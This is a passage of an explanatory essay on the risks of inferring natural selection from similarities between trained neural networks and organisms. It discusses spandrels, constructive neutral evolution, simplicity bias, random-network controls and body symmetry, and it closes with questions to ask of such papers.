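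### Predicting DNA and explaining cells

The same gap between prediction and mechanism appears in models of DNA. These networks learn from the genomes of many species, usually by predicting hidden or upcoming letters, much as a language model learns from text. They can become very good at estimating which sequences are likely without learning how a cell reads its genome.

Suppose that 95 of 100 related species have the letter G at some position in the genome. A model trained on their genomes may learn to give G a probability of about 95% there, and so to give a mutation to A a low probability. The mutation may well be harmful, as the low probability suggests. But a cell has no access to the genomes of other species. The mutation harms it through chemistry, for example because a regulatory protein no longer binds there. The model can predict this harm from the pattern that selection left across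 species, even if it has no internal state that corresponds to the protein.

Orvieto (2026), in *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?*, describes a test by Tang and colleagues of what pretrained DNA models have learned. They used the models' internal activity to predict how DNA and RNA regulate genes, and found no substantial advantage over older machine-learning methods. Orvieto, who designs networks for long sequences, thinks the field has borrowed too much from text and should build models around the features of DNA. The result also counts against the idea that a network discovers the cell's regulatory machinery by learning to predict DNA letters, since knowledge of that machinery should have helped it predict regulation.

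Even a better decoding result would have shown only that the model contains information about gene regulation, not that it combines this information as a cell does. An experiment on two binding sites could test whether it does. Suppose that losing either site halves a gene's activity. If the proteins that bind them act independently, losing both sites should leave a quarter of the activity, but if the proteins work only as a pair, it should still leave half. A model that predicts single mutations correctly can still get the double mutation wrong. Biologists can measure the gene's activity in double mutants and compare it with the model's predictions for pairs of sites that were not in its training data.

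## Ruling out explanations that need no learning

A careful comparison between a trained network and an organism can still go wrong at the last step. The argument is usually that training produces some feature in networks, such as modules or symmetry, because the feature lowers the loss. Organisms have the same feature, so natural selection produced it for the same reason.

The conclusion follows only if organisms would rarely have the feature without that selection. Suppose selection would produce it in 90 lineages out of 100. If only 1 in 100 would have it otherwise, finding the feature multiplies the odds in favour of selection by 90, but if 80 in 100 would have it anyway, finding it multiplies the odds by just 1.125. Experiments on trained networks may help to estimate how often selection would produce the feature, but not how often it would appear without selection, which depends on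 physics, mutation, chance and ancestry.

### Gould and Lewontin's criticism

Biologists argued about this long before they compared organisms with neural networks. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their colleagues of treating nearly every trait as designed by selection for a purpose. Their title refers to St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on four rounded arches. This structure always leaves four spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces where two arches meet, whether or not anyone decorates them. At St Mark's, mosaics fill the spandrels so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around the mosaics.

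A feature's present use may not be the reason it arose. A museum label suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to get up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the animal used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs. Biologists can test that idea by measuring how the sizes of body parts change together.

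Gould and Lewontin objected mainly that biologists rarely tested adaptive explanations in ways that could show them to be wrong. One biologist had put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked it less each time, and he concluded that males guard their mates most closely while another male could still father the young. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have recognised the dummy. Showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid would have distinguished the two explanations. When other researchers repeated the experiment with a related species and found no such guarding, they suggested that replacement mates were scarcer in that species, so both results were still explained as adaptive.

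Gould and Lewontin agreed that selection is the most important cause of evolutionary change, but they wanted biologists to test it against alternatives. Twenty years later, Pigliucci and Kaplan judged in *The fall and rise of Dr Pangloss* that evolutionists had become more careful about adaptive explanations. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* notes that claims of optimal traits still appear without a single alternative hypothesis.

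### Optimality models as a search for constraints

Biologists who use optimality models don't have to assume that animals behave optimally. Such a model calculates the best value of a trait under stated limits, and its failures are useful because a mismatch with the real animal points to a limit that the model left out. Suppose a model predicts that a parent bird should carry seven grubs to the nest on each trip, but the birds carry five. Someone may then measure the beak and find that it holds only five.

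The danger is that a modeller can keep adding limits until the model fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter procedure proposed by the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober. They compare a model that includes only selection with one that adds drift or limits on development. They conclude that selection is a sufficient explanation only if the first model matches the measured values equally well for different individuals in the population and the second does not. In an extensive literature search, they found only four analyses that included the necessary measurements. Because the model with more terms can overfit, both models should also predict cases not used to build them.

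### What "loss function" and "objective" assume

An engineer writes the loss function before training starts, but a biologist who applies the term to an organism usually writes it after seeing the trait, and can nearly always find one that fits. Suppose the loss for a trait x is (x − 10)², which is lowest at 10, but the organism's value is 7. Adding a penalty of 6x to the loss moves its lowest point to 7. One adjustable penalty can explain any single observation in this way. The explanation becomes testable if someone measures the penalty separately, or predicts the trait in a population where the penalty is different. If the penalty is 3x there, x should be 8.5.

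The word "objective" also suggests steady improvement, which selection does not guarantee. Gould and Lewontin give the example of a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. The mutation will spread quickly, but if food limits the number of adults, the extra young die and the population is no larger than before. If a predator switches to eating the young, the population may even shrink, even though selection still favours the mutation.

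Even when an organism comes close to a calculated optimum, as the fly does with its gap genes, many individual parameters are still free to vary, so the optimum can't explain their particular values.

### Physics and growth

Some features result from a body's materials and the way it grows. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher studied V-shaped patterns that appear as ridges, colours, grooves and mineral structures in the shells of brachiopods and many molluscs. In most species the pattern seems to have no use, and some coloured versions are hidden because the clam lives buried or an opaque outer layer covers them. In one clam, the pattern forms translucent windows over algae that live inside the shell, which looks like excellent design. Simple computer simulations of growth from regularly spaced centres can generate the same V-shaped form.

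Seilacher's evidence suggests two signs that a feature results from a constraint. It should appear even where it can't help the organism, and it should vary more there because no selection keeps it exact. In one species whose colour pattern works as camouflage, the pattern varies much less than usual.

### Mutation, drift and neutral complexity

Mutation produces some changes more often than others, and this can push a trait in one direction even if the change brings no advantage. Many enzymes work as pairs of identical protein molecules. If a cell accidentally copies the gene, the two copies can diverge, and a mixed pair with one molecule from each may replace the identical pairs. *Mutational biases contribute to the neutral complexification of protein interaction networks* simulated this with all pairs equally active, so none had an advantage. In more than 60% of the protein structures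 tested, the share of mixed pairs still rose over time because of biases in the effects of mutations. The trend weakened or reversed when mutations could also change how much protein the cell made. Researchers can detect such a bias in living organisms by breeding lines with as little selection as possible and checking which way the trait moves.

Random drift has no preferred direction, so by itself it doesn't explain a steady trend. A process called constructive neutral evolution, which Arlin Stoltzfus described in 1999, can do so. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, explain how drift can make a system more complex without improving it. Gene duplication is the simplest case:

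1. A cell accidentally copies a gene, so the organism has a spare.
2. A mutation disables one function of the first copy. As with the backup in the paradox of robustness, the second copy makes up for the damage, so the mutation may spread by chance.
3. A mutation disables a different function of the second copy, which the first still performs.
4. The organism now needs both copies, and selection removes any further mutation that would lose either.

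The organism now needs two parts to do the job that one did before. Returning to one part would require exactly reversing a damaging mutation, while many other mutations could deepen the dependence on both. In a trained network, two specialised parts would suggest that dividing the work improved performance, but here the division brought no improvement.

Després, Dubé and colleagues (2024), in *Compensatory mutations potentiate constructive neutral evolution by gene duplication*, tested this route in a yeast enzyme that works as a pair of identical molecules. They made nearly every possible single change to the protein and kept those that disabled it. Then they mated yeast strains so that each cell had two different disabled versions, and selected the cells in which the enzyme worked again. Chou, Houghton and colleagues (2024), in *Constructive neutral evolution of homodimer to heterodimer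 transition*, report at least 207 working mixed pairs, none of which made the yeast fitter than the original enzyme did. In one pair, the first version has a broken active site, and the second damages the active site of whatever molecule it pairs with. Two molecules of the same version don't work together, but the mixed pair has one working site.

The experiment shows that the neutral route is possible and that one harmful mutation in each copy is enough. It doesn't show that this route is common in evolution. Chou and colleagues point out that this gene has duplicated several times in yeasts, but the mixed pair hasn't become necessary in any known lineage.

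The best evidence about how a protein actually evolved comes from rebuilding its ancestor and testing it. Researchers did this for a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells. In fungi, one ring of the pump has three kinds of subunit, where the ancestor had two, and the third kind became essential without adding any new function. By contrast, when haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, went from two subunits to four, it immediately gained useful properties, including cooperative binding, in which one oxygen molecule makes it easier for others to attach. Counting parts would not distinguish these two cases. Complexity that brings no benefit should also be more common in lineages with small populations, and bacteria, which tend to have large populations, often have simpler molecular machines than animals and plants do.

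### Common descent

Neural networks that start from different random weights often develop the same internal features. Chris Olah (2021) compares this with convergent evolution in the rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*. Bats and dolphins, for example, evolved echolocation separately.

Most species that share a feature inherited it from a common ancestor. If 28 of 30 networks trained from scratch develop a feature, it arose 28 separate times, but if 28 of 30 mammals have a feature that their common ancestor already had, it arose once. A researcher comparing species therefore has to place the feature on a family tree and count how many times it arose. Common descent explains why a species has a feature, but selection may still prevent the species from losing it. A good test is whether lineages lose the feature after moving to places where it no longer helps.

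### When simple forms are easier to reach

Development can also make some forms far more likely than others, even if every mutation in the DNA is equally likely. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that this accounts for much of the symmetry in nature. They use the example of a monkey typing at random, which must get 1,000 characters right to type "01" 500 times, but only 21 if it is typing a computer program that prints the same string. Similarly, random mutations act on instructions for building a body, so forms with short instructions, such as symmetric ones, should turn up much more often.

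They studied this in a model of proteins that stick together. A genome lists up to 16 kinds of square tile and gives each side of each tile one of 64 numbers. Sides with partner numbers stick, and a shape grows from the first tile until nothing more fits. Copies of one kind of tile with a single pair of matching sides can form a block of four. Two given sides match about 1 time in 64, so a shape that needs three given matches has a chance of about 1 in 262,000.

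In the main simulation, populations of 100 genomes evolved under selection for 16-tile shapes. All 13,079,255 such shapes had the same fitness, but the 17 most symmetric ones made up about 30% of the outcomes, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles, but not why so many were symmetric.

The researchers then drew 100 million genomes at random, with no evolution at all. The frequency of each 16-tile shape in this sample closely predicted how often evolution produced it. Both sets of results fit a general limit on the probability P of a form p:

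P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

K(p) is an estimate of the length of the form's shortest description, here the number of different sticky sides it needs, and a and b are constants for the system. For example, if a = 0.75, a form that needs eight more sticky sides than another has a limit 2⁶, or 64, times lower.

Real molecules follow a similar pattern. In a collection of 34,287 protein complexes, those with few kinds of contact were by far the most common, and the six-part complexes were much more symmetric than possible six-part complexes in general. RNA molecules of 30 letters can fold into about 3 million shapes, but a database of natural RNAs contained only 17,603 of them, mostly simple ones. The frequency of each shape in nature correlated at 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. For molecules of 100 letters, with shapes grouped into broad classes, the correlation was 0.92.

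The third system was a model of the yeast cell cycle, with 60 equations and 156 chemical parameters. Johnston and colleagues tried 5 million random sets of parameters. The rise and fall of one key protein complex in normal yeast was both the simplest and the most frequent pattern they found.

The evidence is strongest for the tiles, where the researchers controlled fitness. Symmetric proteins may have advantages that the model leaves out, and Johnston and colleagues attribute part of the close match between tiles and proteins to chance. There is also a chemical reason for the symmetry. Cortez Romero et al. (2025), in *Symmetry facilitated the evolution of heterospecificity and high order stoichiometry*, explain that a mutation in a symmetric complex changes several contacts at once, so even a weak mutation can greatly affect assembly. Johnston and colleagues expect little bias in traits that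 depend on many genes with plenty of existing variation, such as height.

Neural networks show the same bias toward simplicity. Johnston and colleagues cite work in which deep networks with random parameters mostly computed simple functions, and gradient descent found those functions about as often as random sampling did. A trained network and an organism may therefore both be simple because of the way parameters turn into outputs, even if neither training nor selection favoured simplicity.

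### Random networks as a control

An untrained network can do a surprising amount. Frank illustrates this with a reservoir network, whose internal connections are random and never change. Its 20 nodes receive a fluctuating signal and update by

x(t+1) = (1 − α) x(t) + α tanh(W x(t) + V u(t+1))

where x holds the values of the nodes, u is the input, W and V are tables of random weights, and α sets how quickly nodes respond. The only fitted part is the readout, a weighted sum of the node values that predicts the input two time steps ahead. After fitting on one part of the signal, Frank found that it made good predictions on the rest.

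It works because the nodes still carry traces of earlier inputs. Suppose two unconnected nodes, one with α = 0.5 and the other with α = 0.2, each receive a brief signal of size 1, small enough to ignore the tanh curve. Over the next three steps, the first goes 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and the second 0.2, 0.16, 0.128. The ratio of the first to the second falls from 2.5 to 1.6 to 1.0, so the pair indicates how long ago the signal came. Two proteins that break down at different speeds would do the same in a cell. A biologist who decoded the time since the last meal from those proteins might conclude that selection had built a clock, even though the different decay rates alone would explain the result.

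Frank suggests that randomly connected networks may solve a puzzle about how responses first evolve. Sensing a change is useless without a response, yet a response requires sensing. If a random network already carries information about the surroundings, only a readout has to evolve. Later selection might make the network more orderly and obscure its random origin, or it might be too weak to do so. The detailed wiring of a circuit may therefore reveal little about its function.

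Researchers who claim that selection shaped a circuit's wiring should build random networks with the same number of nodes and connections and the same range of connection strengths, then fit only the readout. If the feature they attribute to selection is as common in these networks as in the organism, the wiring needs no further explanation, and if it is more common in the organism, only the difference does. Kaneko and Kikuchi used a similar control for robustness. Robustness can also be a by-product of selection for something else, and comparing with random networks alone won't detect this.

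### Body symmetry and repeated segments

Olah's note is a good test case for all these alternatives. He compares DNA to a network's weights, and the repeated segments of a body to weight sharing, the use of the same weights in several places in a network. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, applies one small set of weights at every position. On a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, a 5 by 5 patch fits in 576 positions, so sharing reduces the number of weights from 14,400 to 25. Olah suggests that symmetry and segments "presumably" let DNA describe complex bodies more efficiently too. He calls the note speculative and observes that engineers usually design weight sharing, whereas in organisms it had to evolve.

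The human heart, liver and stomach are all lopsided, which is evidence against the idea that selection favoured symmetric bodies because they need less DNA. Symmetric organs would save DNA just as symmetric legs do. Selection for movement fits the evidence better, because it favours a symmetric outside, since legs of unequal length make an animal walk badly, but allows a lopsided inside.

Growth could also produce symmetry without selection for it. Every cell has the same DNA, so sharing comes automatically with a body of many cells, as Olah notes. Once an embryo has a head end and a tail end, and a back and a belly, its left and right halves grow under the same conditions with the same genes. They will be mirror images unless some signal makes them differ. One mutation usually changes both sides together, so selection rarely has lopsided variants to act on. Breeding flies for a longer left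 wing would test this. If the left wing lengthens only when the right one does, development is restricting the variation.

Common descent greatly reduces the number of independent cases. Humans, insects and worms all belong to the Bilateria, a group whose two-sided symmetry evolved early in the history of animals. Its more than a million species therefore count as close to one independent case of that symmetry. Segmented bodies may have evolved separately in earthworms, insects and vertebrates, but biologists still disagree.

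Under constructive neutral evolution, by contrast, an extra segment could begin as a spare and become necessary as its neighbours lost functions. This might explain why segments specialise, but not why they stay alike. In the yeast enzyme, the neutral process turned a symmetric pair into an asymmetric one.

The bias towards simple forms predicts symmetry, but the evidence for it is weaker in bodies than in molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the bias in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins devised as a simple model of development, and warns that clear evidence from real embryos will be harder to obtain. *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) responds to two critics who had raised the asymmetry of brains. It accepts that asymmetry can be useful, and predicts that earlier forms should be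 simpler than later ones and that random mutations should tend to make forms simpler. It cites examples from mammal teeth and the leaves of flowering plants.

Mutations can test whether segments resemble shared weights. Changing one shared weight changes the output at every position, so a mutation in a shared instruction should alter every segment. The seven early stripes of the fly embryo only partly fit this pattern. Some stripes have their own enhancers, so damage to one enhancer can remove a single stripe, even though the stripes look as if one rule produced them all.

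Shared DNA and a common ancestor explain most of what we see in two-sided symmetry, and the demands of movement probably help to maintain it. Symmetry may save DNA, but there is no evidence that selection acted on that saving.

### Questions to ask of a paper

- Do untrained networks have the feature? Look for a comparison with random networks of the same size and density. If they have it as often, training doesn't explain it.
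- Does the feature appear where it is useless? A pattern on a buried shell points to growth or physics.
- How many times did it evolve? The paper should count origins on a family tree and not species.
- Does mutation produce it without selection? Lines bred with little selection, or randomly generated genomes, should show how often.
- Does the simpler version do worse? If an organism with a rebuilt ancestral part grows just as well, the added complexity may be neutral.
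- Did the researchers fix the loss function before they saw the trait? A correct numerical prediction for a new population or environment is good evidence that they did not fit it afterwards.
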